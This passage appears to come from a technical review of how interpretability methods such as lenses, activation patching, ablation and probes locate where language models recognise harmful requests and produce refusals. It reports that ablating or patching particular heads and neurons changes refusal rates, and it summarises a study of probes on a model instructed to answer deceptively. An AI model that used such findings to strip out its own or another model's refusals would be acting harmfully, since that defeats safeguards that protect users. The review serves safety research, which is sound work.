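Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Researchers can compute the average similarity between pairs of harmless prompts, then between harmless and harmful prompts, and look for the layer where the two averages diverge. This method needs no labels beyond the two groups, but it can miss a small difference that matters. The states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, although their second entries are opposite and a probe could separate them perfectly. The averages may therefore diverge several layers after the point where a probe could first detect harmfulness.

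### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens converts an intermediate state into words by applying the model's final output step to a state $h$ from an earlier layer:

$$z(h) = W_U\,\phi(h)$$

Here $\phi$ is the final normalisation, $W_U$ is the output matrix, and $z_i(h)$ is the score for token $i$. Weng and colleagues choose a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal tokens and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance tokens, then compute what they call the refusal evidence score:

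$$\text{RES}(h) = \log\sum_{r\in\mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log\sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

A score of 2 means that the refusal tokens together are about 7.4 times as probable as the compliance tokens. The change in this score across an update shows how much the update pushes towards refusal. An update might push towards refusal on every prompt, so the average change on harmless prompts is subtracted from the average change on harmful ones.

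The logit lens works poorly in early layers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is highly informative for the final third of a network but often produces gibberish near the start, where the state is not yet in the format that the output matrix reads. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the lens's top guesses in early layers were mostly tokens outside the thousand most frequent, probably because most of the vocabulary lies there. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) shows that in GPT-Neo-2.7B the lens favours some tokens over others until the very end of the network. A refusal score based on the lens will therefore tend to detect refusal late, and a low score at layer 5 is weak evidence that nothing there promotes refusal.

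The tuned lens adds a correction for each layer, which multiplies the state by a trained matrix $A_\ell$ and adds a trained vector $b_\ell$:

$$p_\ell = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\phi(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big)$$

Training adjusts the correction until $p_\ell$ is as close as possible to the model's final output probabilities. This makes predictions from early layers more sensible, but it also makes the lens a kind of probe for the final answer. If "bomb" usually leads to a refusal, the correction can learn to map traces of "bomb" to "Sorry", even if the model itself only makes that connection 20 layers later. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* tested whether bias from training the corrections explained its early-layer results and concluded that it did not. Results about refusals would need a similar check.

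### Activation patching and the refused pie

To find out by activation patching whether the state at a given position and layer matters for refusal, an experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run a harmful prompt, store its internal states and record a refusal score. This is the clean run, a name for the run that shows the behaviour under study.
2. Run a matching harmless prompt and record its score. This is the corrupted run.
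3. Run the harmless prompt again, but overwrite the chosen state with the stored one and let the remaining layers continue from there.
4. Compute how much of the difference between the two original scores the patch recovers.

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{harmless}}}{s_{\text{harmful}} - s_{\text{harmless}}}$$

If the harmful prompt scores 6, the harmless one −4 and the patched run 1, the recovery is 0.5. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) uses the term "denoising" for copying the harmful state into the harmless run, which tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the harmless state into the harmful run is "noising", which tests whether the original state is necessary.

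*Refusal mechanisms*, a 2023 study from a Berkeley research programme, applied the method to Llama-2-7b-chat. The experimenters wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests modelled on "Tell me how to make a bomb" and "Tell me how to make a pie". They measured refusal as the model's score for "Sorry" minus its score for "Sure" at the last position. They then patched the harmful run's residual stream into the harmless run, one position and layer at a time.

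Two of the strong effects were unsurprising. Patching the object's position in early layers effectively turned "pie" into "bomb", and patching the last position in late layers carried over a nearly finished answer. But patching position 17 in layers 5 to 15 of 32 (relative depth 0.16 to 0.48) also had a strong effect. The token there is an opening bracket, which begins the marker that closes the user's turn and is the same in every prompt.

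When the experimenters patched the bracket's state at layer 9 into the pie request, the model refused to explain how to make "a pie or any other harmful or illegal item" and warned that making one without proper training could be dangerous. The patch therefore changed how the model treated the request without removing the information that it was about a pie, which later positions could read from the word itself.

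Most of the effect came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10. The experimenters then intervened on only the six heads that contributed most at that position.

| Intervention on the six heads | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Use their outputs from a harmful prompt | how to make a pie | Offers to help, but rules out pies with drugs or underage labour |
| Use the same outputs at double strength | how to make a pie | Refuses |
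| Use their outputs from a harmless prompt | harmful request | Still refuses strongly |
| Ablate the heads | harmful request | Still refuses strongly |

The six heads are enough to produce a refusal, at least at double strength, but the model can refuse without them. The experiment supports the weaker versions of the claim about early layers, because the state at layer 9, just inside the early third, already holds something that later layers can turn into a refusal. It does not show that the outcome is decided at that layer, because more than 20 layers still have to act on the signal and the experimenters didn't test what else could override it. The evidence also comes from 32 short requests about making objects, although preliminary tests with other prompt templates gave similar results, with four refusal heads in common.

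Patching the bracket cannot show where the model recognised the danger, either. The heads may have detected it, or MLPs at "bomb" may have detected it earlier and the heads may have just copied the result. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier ones. They instead keep the prompt fixed and copy weights from a specialised model into its base model to find which trained parameters are the source of the behaviour.

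### Zero and mean ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The simplest version, zero ablation, sets the component's output to zero. *reward-lens* (2026) points out that this takes the model outside its normal range of states. If a neuron's value usually lies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero may disrupt later layers whatever the neuron does, and the model could stop refusing only because it no longer works properly.

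Mean ablation instead uses the neuron's average value, here about 5. The result depends on which prompts are averaged. Li and colleagues used safe queries, so their replacement tests what would happen if the neuron responded as it does on average to safe queries. Changing almost any neuron shifts the output slightly, so they also patched 300 control neurons and confirmed only the candidates whose effect clearly exceeded that of the controls. The average can still be a value the neuron never takes, such as 5 for a neuron that is always either 0 or 10. Resample ablation avoids this by using the neuron's value from another real prompt.

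### Following a signal between components

Suppose a head in layer 8 detects harm and a head in layer 14 promotes refusal. Patching the layer-8 head affects everything after it, so a change in the answer doesn't show that the signal went through the layer-14 head. Path patching isolates that route. In the version from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the experimenter replaces the output of the layer-8 head, keeps all other heads at their original outputs, lets the MLPs recompute, and records the output that the layer-14 head computes from these inputs. In a final run on the original prompt, the experimenter inserts only that output and measures the answer. Any change in the answer must come from the layer-8 head's effect on the layer-14 head, with no other head in between. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) developed the technique into a general framework for testing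 claims about which routes matter.

Chu and colleagues tested a similar link with a simpler swap. They exchanged the outputs of heads that attend to words like "bomb" between paired harmful and harmless prompts, and measured how much a separate group of refusal heads contributed to refusing. In five of six models, inserting the harmless outputs into the harmful run closed 20 to 35% of the gap in that contribution between the two runs. The reverse swap closed 39 to 71%. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were only 0.7% and 18.2%. So even in the other five models, much of the difference in the refusal heads must come through other paths.

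Researchers can also test a route with mediation, which means undoing part of an intervention's effect. Weng and colleagues patched attention updates in earlier layers, which shifted the final refusal score. They then repeated the patch but restored the later MLP updates to their original values. For example, if the patch lowers the score from 6 to 2 and restoring the MLP updates brings it back to 5, three quarters of the shift depended on changes in those updates. In their experiment, restoring later MLP updates removed substantially more of the shift than restoring a matched set of attention updates. The shares for different routes need not add up to 100%, because the components interact.

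### Readable but not used

Experiments can measure how much of what a probe reads affects the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after instructing the model to answer deceptively when labeling statements true or false. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a state into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They ranked the features twice, once by how strongly the probe's weights pointed along them and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common.

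Removing 16 of the shared features changed the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed it on 6%, compared with 1% for random features. On statements not used to choose the features, the gap between shared and probe-only features was narrower, at 12% and 8.5%. The probe relied on some features the model used, but its weights alone did not show which ones.

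Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, found a wider gap in Pythia, a family of base models with public snapshots from different stages of training. Probes read the target variable almost perfectly from the earliest snapshot at every model size. Xun then added the probe's direction to the state and measured whether the right answer became more likely. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and snapshot, the effect was no larger than random directions would produce, and in four others it made the right answer less likely. These results show that a near-perfect probe may not give an experimenter a way to control the model. The models may still have used the variable, either by reading it along another direction or by reading it at several layers at once.

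Probe scores also can't rank layers by importance when every layer reaches the maximum score. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe on Chameleon-7B, which handles both text and images, was perfectly accurate at every layer, although the layers differed in their causal effect. If a probe could read harmfulness equally well from layer 2 to layer 31, its scores would not show which of those layers the refusal depended on.

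### Steerable but not readable

Nadaf studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task. To build one for naming capitals, the experimenter averages the state at the last token over prompts with 15 solved examples, then subtracts the same average over prompts without examples. Adding the result to the state on a new prompt should make the model name the capital without seeing any examples.

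Nadaf tested 12 such tasks on six models, measuring how often the steered model answered correctly and how often the logit lens ranked the correct answer among its top ten tokens when the model was not steered. Of the 72 task-model combinations, 58 passed a 10% threshold on both measures, and 10 passed only on steering. For capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, adding a vector at layer 4 gave 88% accuracy, but the lens ranked the answer in its top ten at most 5.6% of the time at any layer. A simplified tuned lens closed almost none of these gaps. The neural-network probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases.

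Nadaf concludes that function vectors encode instructions, such as "name the capital", which later layers carry out. That would explain why the vectors worked best around layers 2 to 8, while answers became readable around layers 28 to 32. But part of the gap may come from the scoring. Steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, while the lens test counted only the prediction for the next token.

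An early layer can therefore be a good place to intervene on refusals even if no verdict can be read from it. Adding a vector at layer 4 might make a model refuse because later layers respond to it, but the model's own early layers may never produce anything similar. The geometry of the vectors also predicts their effect poorly. Nadaf applied vectors built from one wording of a task to another wording. The cosine similarity between the two wordings' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in success than the task alone did.

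### Self-repair and redundancy

Removing a component can have little effect because another one compensates. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablate one attention layer, a later one often makes up for it. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such self-repair for many individual heads in later layers, although ablating them still changed the output slightly. Backup routes could explain why Llama-2-7b-chat kept refusing without its six refusal heads.

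Li and colleagues repeated their search for safety neurons in models that take both images and text, because a single pass would have missed neurons that become active only when the first set is silent. After finding a first set, they held it at its average value for safe queries and ran the whole search again on the altered model, for up to three rounds. Across ten models, they found an average of 88 neurons for text, less than 0.01% of the total. Ablating them together lowered refusal rates by 9 to 33 percentage points.

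Redundancy also affects single directions. A common test removes a probe's direction from the state and checks whether the model gets worse:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, shows with a simple example why this can fail. Suppose a state stores the same value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first entry. Removing that direction leaves $(0, y)$, so the old probe fails but a new one can read the second entry. If the model also reads the second entry, its performance won't change, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that it never needed the information.

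Jiang found this pattern in small networks trained on artificial tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd number of ones so far. After Jiang removed one direction, a newly trained probe did as well as before, and on two of the three tasks the networks lost less than 5% of their accuracy above chance. Jiang then removed one direction after another until new probes failed or 100 directions had been removed. The networks lost 78 to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, but at most 4% when equally many random directions were removed. The layer where a probe works best can also differ from the layer where removing its direction does the most damage. In a fine-tuned 12-layer Pythia model that counted nested brackets, the probe worked best at layer 11, while removing its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

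### The choice of contrast prompts

The result of patching depends on the comparison prompt, as Ferrando and Voita's example with years showed. Comparing "How do I kill a person?" with a request for a cake recipe changes the topic, the verb and the presence of an alarming word, so a patch that causes a refusal might carry only a reaction to "kill". Comparing it with "How do I kill a process?" keeps that word, but would miss any component that reacts to "kill" in both prompts. Using both comparisons would help distinguish a response to the word from a response to the harmful request.

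Results also depend on the number of prompts and the method. Frank used pairs of sensitive and ordinary prompts to search for the heads in Qwen3-8B that start a refusal. When Frank swapped head outputs in both directions, a head in layer 17 had the strongest combined effect of ten candidates. Ranked by its direct contribution to the output, the same head came 149th of 1,152 with 24 pairs of prompts and 292nd with 120. It may start a process that later heads amplify, which a ranking by direct contribution would miss. Even in the swaps, the head accounted for only about 1% of the gap in one direction and 0.3% in the other.

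## How early harmful requests can be told apart

Researchers' estimates of where harmful requests become recognisable range from the first layer to the last few. Much of this variation comes from how they measure the model's states and which harmless prompts they use for comparison. The choice of measure helps explain why one study of chat models finds a clear separation after a single layer while another finds none until about layer 6.

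### Classifiers at every layer

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained a separate set of simple classifiers for each layer to tell harmful prompts from normal ones, using the layer's state at the last position of the prompt. Some classifiers were linear, and others were small neural networks with 100 hidden neurons. They tested base and chat versions of models from five families, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from three public collections, including AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions that many later studies also use. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal prompts.

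Both types of classifier scored close to chance on the embeddings, before layer 0. Their accuracy approached 80% after layer 0 and exceeded 95% a few layers later. Base models gave about the same results as chat models. Zhou and colleagues concluded that models learn ethical concepts during pretraining, and that safety training mainly connects these concepts to refusals.

They then made the task harder by adding jailbreaks as a third class. They built these with three automated methods, which add odd strings of characters to a request or wrap it in a scenario. The table gives the linear classifier's accuracy at each layer, with the neural network's accuracy at layer 0 for comparison. Guessing would score about 0.33.

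| Model | Embedding | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Neural network, layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.313 | 0.853 | 0.909 | 0.980 | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.971 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 0.313 | 0.889 | 0.960 | 0.969 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.971 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.313 | 0.758 | 0.856 | 0.911 | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.987 |
| Llama-3-70b-Instruct | 0.313 | 0.722 | 0.767 | 0.822 | 0.902 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
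| Mistral-7b-v0.2 | 0.313 | 0.318 | 0.613 | 0.831 | 0.960 | 0.996 | 0.973 |
| Falcon-7b-Instruct | 0.313 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.989 | 0.984 | 0.993 | 0.976 |

In all six models, the linear classifier passes 95% accuracy within the first tenth of the network. The Mistral row shows how much this result depends on the classifier. At layer 0, the linear classifier does no better than guessing, while the neural network gets 97% of the same states right. The information may be there in a form that a linear classifier can't use. The gap may also come from the default settings Zhou and colleagues used for the linear classifier, which can make it learn very little from states with small numbers unless the states are rescaled first. Part of the rise in accuracy over the first few layers could then reflect larger numbers rather than more information.

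Zhou and colleagues also inferred that jailbreaks are unlikely to prevent the model's early layers from detecting harm. The three-way test doesn't establish this, because it treats jailbreaks as a separate class. A classifier could identify them by their odd strings and scenarios without any information about harm. Testing it on harmless requests with the same strings and scenarios would show whether it relies on them.

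### Average similarity between prompts

*Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* instead compares, layer by layer, the average cosine similarity of pairs of harmless prompts with that of pairs that mix a harmless prompt with a harmful one. Li, Yao and colleagues found no difference between the two averages in the first layers. A gap then opened over a band of layers, which they call the safety layers. They found no such gap in any layer of base models.

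On this evidence, recognition of harm starts later than Zhou and colleagues claim, and it comes from safety training rather than pretraining.

The gap shows only roughly where these layers are. To locate them more precisely, Li, Yao and colleagues multiplied the weights in a candidate band by a constant and measured the resulting change in over-refusal.

An effect of this kind is evidence that the layers contribute to refusals, which the cosine gap alone could not provide. It is weaker evidence that they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Models often over-refuse because a request contains alarming words, so the procedure may find the layers that respond most strongly to such words, whether or not the request is dangerous.

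Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, ran a similar test one layer at a time. They scaled a layer's attention and MLP up, then down, and compared the number of safe responses to 36,000 harmful queries in 18 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, layer 8 had a strong effect in many of the languages, which fits the band that Li, Yao and colleagues found in the previous Llama model. But layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. The second and third most sensitive layers had effects comparable to the first. A band located with English prompts may therefore miss layers that matter in other languages.

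### How the two measures can disagree

Both results can be correct, even for the same set of states, because a probe can detect a small but consistent difference that barely changes the average cosine similarity.

Suppose a state has 4,096 entries and is the sum of up to three parts. Every prompt contributes the same vector of length 10, because the template and the last token never change. Each prompt also adds its own random variation, with a squared length of 20 spread evenly over all directions. Harmful prompts then add one more vector, of length 1, at right angles to the shared one. Independent random vectors in so many dimensions are almost at right angles to each other, so the average similarities are approximately

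$$\cos(\text{harmless},\text{harmless}) \approx \frac{100}{120} = 0.833$$

$$\cos(\text{harmless},\text{harmful}) \approx \frac{100}{\sqrt{120 \cdot 121}} = 0.830$$

A gap of 0.003 would be too small to notice on a graph. In the direction of the harmful vector, however, the random variation has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{20/4096} \approx 0.07$, so the harmful prompts are shifted by about 14 standard deviations and a probe that finds this direction will make no mistakes. If the harmful vector grows to length 5, the second similarity falls to 0.758 and the gap becomes easy to see, while the probe's AUC stays at its maximum of 1.

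Zhou and colleagues saw something similar when they also plotted the states with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a flat map so that close neighbours stay close. In most models, the harmful and normal prompts separated clearly only after 8 or 9 layers, well after the classifiers had passed 95%. In base models, t-SNE did not separate them well, although the classifiers did. The t-SNE results, which don't depend on labels, therefore roughly agree with *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, while the results from classifiers trained with labels on the same models and prompts support the opposite conclusion.

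The absence of a gap in base models therefore doesn't show that they lack the information. Safety training may enlarge a small existing difference, which would explain the results of both studies. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that a difference like this grows with depth. It uses 500 harmful and benign prompts for each model and measures how far the average state lies along a harm direction. The harmful average rises steadily from layer 8 to layer 32, while the benign average stays within one standard deviation of zero. Some of the rise could occur because residual stream vectors usually get longer in later layers.

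This reconciliation assumes that the early classifiers detect harmfulness. They might instead detect some other difference between a list of harmful instructions and a set of questions written by GPT-4.

### What else could separate the prompts

Under a fixed chat template, every prompt ends in the same token with the same embedding, so even an overfitted classifier could not use that embedding to tell prompts apart. This would explain why Zhou and colleagues' linear classifier scored exactly 0.313 on the embeddings of every model, the score it would get by giving every test prompt the same label. They took this chance-level score as evidence that their classifiers were not overfitting, but the classifiers at layer 0 and above could still rely on vocabulary.

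Zhou and colleagues ran two further checks using only the 500 normal prompts. When they assigned labels at random, the classifiers' accuracy stayed near 50% without the template, but with it averaged about 67% in some Mistral and Llama 3 models. Simple memorisation is therefore an unlikely explanation for accuracies above 95%. In the second check, they used the classifiers to separate prompts written by GPT-4 from those written by Claude. All of these prompts were harmless and covered similar topics, yet average accuracy across the layers was again around 95%. Claude's prompts were somewhat longer, at 13.9 tokens against 9.8, but they could not determine whether length was the reason.

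This is a serious problem for the main result. If a classifier can tell which of two language models wrote a harmless question, it can probably tell either model's questions from those in AdvBench. It could then reach 95% without using harmfulness.

The structure of layer 0 gives another reason to suspect vocabulary. The input at each position is still only the embedding $e_s$ of the token there. Leaving out normalisation, the attention update at the last position $T$ is

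$$a_0(T) = \sum_h \sum_{s \le T} A^h_{T,s}\, W_h\, e_s$$

where $A^h_{T,s}$ is the attention weight of head $h$ and $W_h$ is the matrix that turns an embedding into that head's output. A linear probe with weights $w$ then computes

$$w \cdot a_0(T) = \sum_h \sum_{s \le T} A^h_{T,s}\, c_h(s), \qquad c_h(s) = w \cdot W_h\, e_s$$

Each $c_h(s)$ depends only on which token is at position $s$. The probe therefore adds up a fixed score for each word, weighted by attention, much as a spam filter does. Suppose the scores are 3 for "kill", 1 for "person", −2 for "Python" and −1 for "process", with equal attention to each word. "How do I kill a person?" gets 4 and "How do I kill a Python process?" gets 0, so the probe handles this pair correctly. But it would also wrongly subtract 2 from the score of a request for a Python script that steals passwords.

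The MLP in layer 0 can combine words to some extent, and from layer 1 onwards attention can read states that already combine several words. The argument therefore only covers the start of the network, but that is where accuracy jumps from chance to around 80%. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) confirms that a linear probe can identify the input token very accurately from the earliest layers. That probe's accuracy falls towards the middle layers, partly recovers, and drops again near the end. Representations therefore don't shift steadily from words to meaning with depth, and a probe on a later layer can still rely on vocabulary.

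A feature as simple as length can help distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that the harmful prompts in its data averaged 86 characters and the benign ones 74, and that length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.654. The paper also notes that tests with shuffled labels can't show which difference between the two groups a probe has detected.

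*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested whether probes learn such shortcuts. The probes reached at least 98% accuracy when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. But a classifier that only counted words and short phrases scored 84 to 100%, mostly above 95%, so the probes' high accuracy is weak evidence that they used anything more. On new datasets the probes often failed. One trained on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct detected 99.5% of the test prompts from familiar sources, but only 41.7% of AdvBench and 29.0% of HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests.

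GPT-4o then replaced the harmful content of each request with something harmless but kept its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe trained on AdvBench and ordinary instructions still labelled 79% of these cleaned AdvBench prompts as malicious. When GPT-4o also rephrased them, the share fell to 4%, so the probe had evidently learned the phrasing of AdvBench requests. On the safe half of XSTest, which is full of words like "kill", the probes wrongly labelled 40 to 80% of prompts as malicious.

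The main probes in this study read the last layer, and probes on the first and middle layers had the same weakness. The shortcut therefore comes from the training data, not from something particular to early layers. A probe learns the easiest difference between its training examples, and phrasing remains detectable at every layer. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) shows a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its probes for different categories of harm were accurate throughout the network, apart from a dip at layer 2, but their average accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.65 on prompts from outside the training distribution.

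Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that the probes learn superficial patterns rather than the meaning of harmfulness, and their experiments support this. The states may still represent harmfulness, because a probe trained on prompts that can be classified by phrasing alone can succeed without using that representation.

### Prompts that share their alarming words

To remove the keyword shortcut, researchers need harmful and harmless prompts that use the same words. Swapping a single word does not always remove the shortcut. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses 240 pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", which have the same grammar, but a list of bad words would still separate them. In XSTest, both prompts in a pair contain the same alarming word in different contexts.

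In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) compared an easy and a hard condition in the same models. The easy condition contrasted AdvBench with Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the hard condition contrasted the two halves of XSTest. Prompt length alone gave an AUC of 0.688 on the easy prompts and 0.534 on the hard ones, so XSTest removes most of that cue. Balani and Panda trained a linear probe at every layer on the last token of the prompt and noted which layer's probe worked best.

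In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, the best layer for probing moved from 13 to 23 when the prompts became hard. In Aya-Expanse-8B, which has 32 layers, it moved from 3 to 20. Probes at those later layers separated the English XSTest prompts almost perfectly, with AUCs of 0.997 and 0.998. The hidden states there therefore hold enough information to distinguish killing a person from killing a process, but probes read it best well past the first third of the layers.

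The layer numbers allow only a rough comparison. The easy probes reached an AUC of 1.000, and when many layers score nearly that well, tiny differences determine which is best. The result also identifies the layer where look-alikes are easiest to separate, while the claim about early layers concerns where they first become separable. A probe at layer 8 might score 0.95 and still rank below one at layer 23. XSTest also contains 25 prompts of each type, which Balani and Panda split at random, so the training set probably included prompts very similar to those in the test set.

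All the prompts were also translated into nine other languages, and the English-trained probes still worked on the easy ones without retraining. Even the probe at layer 3 of Aya separated harmful from harmless requests in Amharic with an AUC of 0.912. A list of English words could hardly do that, so an early layer must already represent something more general, perhaps the topic or the type of request. Prompt length may also have helped, since differences in length can survive translation.

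On the hard prompts, the AUC for Amharic fell to 0.547 in Aya and 0.561 in Qwen, barely better than guessing. Swahili and Telugu dropped to between 0.77 and 0.80, while French and Spanish stayed at 0.99 or above. Poor translation explains only part of this. Telugu and Vietnamese translations scored about equally well when the researchers translated them back into English, but Qwen's AUC fell by 0.208 from easy to hard prompts in Telugu and by 0.019 in Vietnamese. A model can evidently represent that a request in a given language sounds dangerous without clearly representing whether it is dangerous, at least in a form that a probe trained on English can detect.

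*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) used a stricter test on four base models. Tsatsos divided XSTest into eight groups, each with safe prompts and the unsafe prompts that share their alarming words. He trained the probe on seven groups and tested it on the eighth, so the relevant words never appeared in training. The probes beat the best text-only classifier, tested the same way, by 0.15 to 0.20 AUC in all four models.

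This is good evidence for one part of Zhou and colleagues' claim, that base models represent a difference between unsafe and safe prompts that goes beyond vocabulary, even before any safety training. It doesn't show that this difference arises in early layers. Tsatsos chose the layer for each test using only the training groups, and the typical choices were layers 17 of 32, 18 of 28, 43 of 64 and 40 of 48. The lowest choice in the Llama model was layer 12, just inside the middle third. Again, these are the best layers, not necessarily the first usable ones.

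Tsatsos averaged the state over the last eight tokens of each prompt, without a template. Many XSTest questions are not much longer than that, so the average often includes the alarming word and its object. The probes could therefore use information that had not yet reached the end of the prompt.

*Before the Last Token* (2026) applies one fixed probe to every token of a prompt instead of only the last, and shows that the score can depend heavily on the token's position. For a Llama model on XSTest, the highest score anywhere in the prompt averaged 0.998, compared with 0.229 at the final token. The probe may be reacting to a word like "kill" where it appears, and that reaction may disappear by the end of the prompt, once the context is clear. But taking the highest of many scores also raises the result, so some of the difference would appear even if the probe's scores were only noise.

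The choice of training prompts helps explain why some studies find that models can't recognise harmless requests that sound harmful. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained probes at each layer of three chat models, using 100 malicious prompts and 100 Alpaca instructions. They then applied the probes to 100 prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound harmful. The probes classified these much like the malicious prompts, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that models struggle to distinguish the two kinds. However, the training set contained no harmless prompts with alarming content, so the probes were never trained to make that distinction.

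Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, which is designed to test the distinction between harmful prompts and harmless ones that look alarming, and then tested them on OR-Bench. These probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts. Their advantage over the text-only classifier also shrank in some models, to between 0.03 and 0.20 AUC. Tsatsos infers that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. Better training prompts reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

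A different set of matched prompts produced a much larger failure. According to Balani and Panda, Schwarz (2026) found that the AUC of a difference-of-means probe fell from at least 0.996 on unrelated datasets to between 0.590 and 0.690 on harmful and harmless requests matched by topic and form. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) describes how to build such pairs. The two requests share a topic and have a similar frame but ask for different actions, only one of which would enable harm. Language models wrote the candidates, and the researchers reviewed every pair by hand. The direction again came from AdvBench and Alpaca. A direction fitted to easy prompts mostly fails on hard ones, but another direction in the same state might succeed.

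In a study posted on the forum LessWrong, Hoffend (2025) compared pairs of harmless and harmful prompts with the alarming words removed from both. One harmless prompt asks how to make a device that produces a loud bang for a theatre production. Its harmful counterpart asks for a compressed air device whose shockwave could shatter windows in a crowded area. Hoffend measured the cosine distance between the two prompts in each pair in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, then subtracted the distance between the harmless prompt and a paraphrase of it. For ordinary harmful requests, this difference grew from about 0.002 at layer 0 to about 0.35 at layer 79, the last layer.

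That looks like slow recognition over the whole network, but the size of a cosine difference doesn't show how useful it is for telling prompts apart. A difference of 0.002 at layer 0 may be too small to matter, or it may be consistent enough for a probe to find easily. Hoffend acknowledges that the harmful versions are also often longer and more specific, so the distance may partly reflect how much detail a prompt contains.

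Models also appear to need more layers to recognise disguised requests. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained probes on a version of the SALAD-Bench safety benchmark strengthened with attacks. Their accuracy was as low as 76% in the shallow layers and peaked at 93% in later ones.

Li, Song and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find features in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that respond to harmful queries, and picked representative ones from four layers. The features at layer 3 responded to local cues such as spying and lying, and those at layer 7 to concrete scenarios, including bomb making. Layer 11 had features for illicit requests and hiding evidence, and layer 15 for broad categories such as illegal activity and abuse. This suggests that the model reacts to words first and forms something closer to a judgment of the request later. However, the examples come only from harmful queries, so the features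 at layer 11 might respond just as strongly to a novelist asking how a character would hide evidence.

### Reported depths

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) adds three more models, including two released in 2026, and finds that a linear probe best separates malicious from benign prompts about two thirds of the way through the layers. The table compares these results with the others, using each study's reported layer numbers. Some studies count layers from 0 and others from 1, and some count the embedding as a layer, so a relative depth may be off by up to 0.04.

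| Study | Model (layers) | Harmless prompts | What happens there | Layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat (32) | written by GPT-4 and Claude | three-way linear classifier passes 95% | 2 | 0.06 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-3-70b-Instruct (80) | written by GPT-4 and Claude | three-way linear classifier passes 95% | 5 | 0.06 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7b-chat (32) | written by GPT-4 and Claude | t-SNE shows separate groups | 8–9 | 0.26–0.29 |
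| *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct (32) | normal queries | safety layers, from cosine gap and scaling | 6–12 | 0.19–0.39 |
| Balani and Panda | Aya-Expanse-8B (32) | Alpaca | probe works best | 3 | 0.10 |
| Balani and Panda | Aya-Expanse-8B (32) | XSTest look-alikes | probe works best | 20 | 0.65 |
| Balani and Panda | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28) | Alpaca | probe works best | 13 | 0.48 |
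| Balani and Panda | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (28) | XSTest look-alikes | probe works best | 23 | 0.85 |
| Tsatsos | Llama-3.1-8B base (32) | XSTest look-alikes | best layer for unseen alarming words | 17 | 0.55 |
| Tsatsos | Qwen2.5-Math-7B base (28) | XSTest look-alikes | best layer for unseen alarming words | 18 | 0.67 |
| Tsatsos | Qwen2.5-32B base (64) | XSTest look-alikes | best layer for unseen alarming words | 43 | 0.68 |
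| Tsatsos | Qwen2.5-14B base (48) | XSTest look-alikes | best layer for unseen alarming words | 40 | 0.85 |
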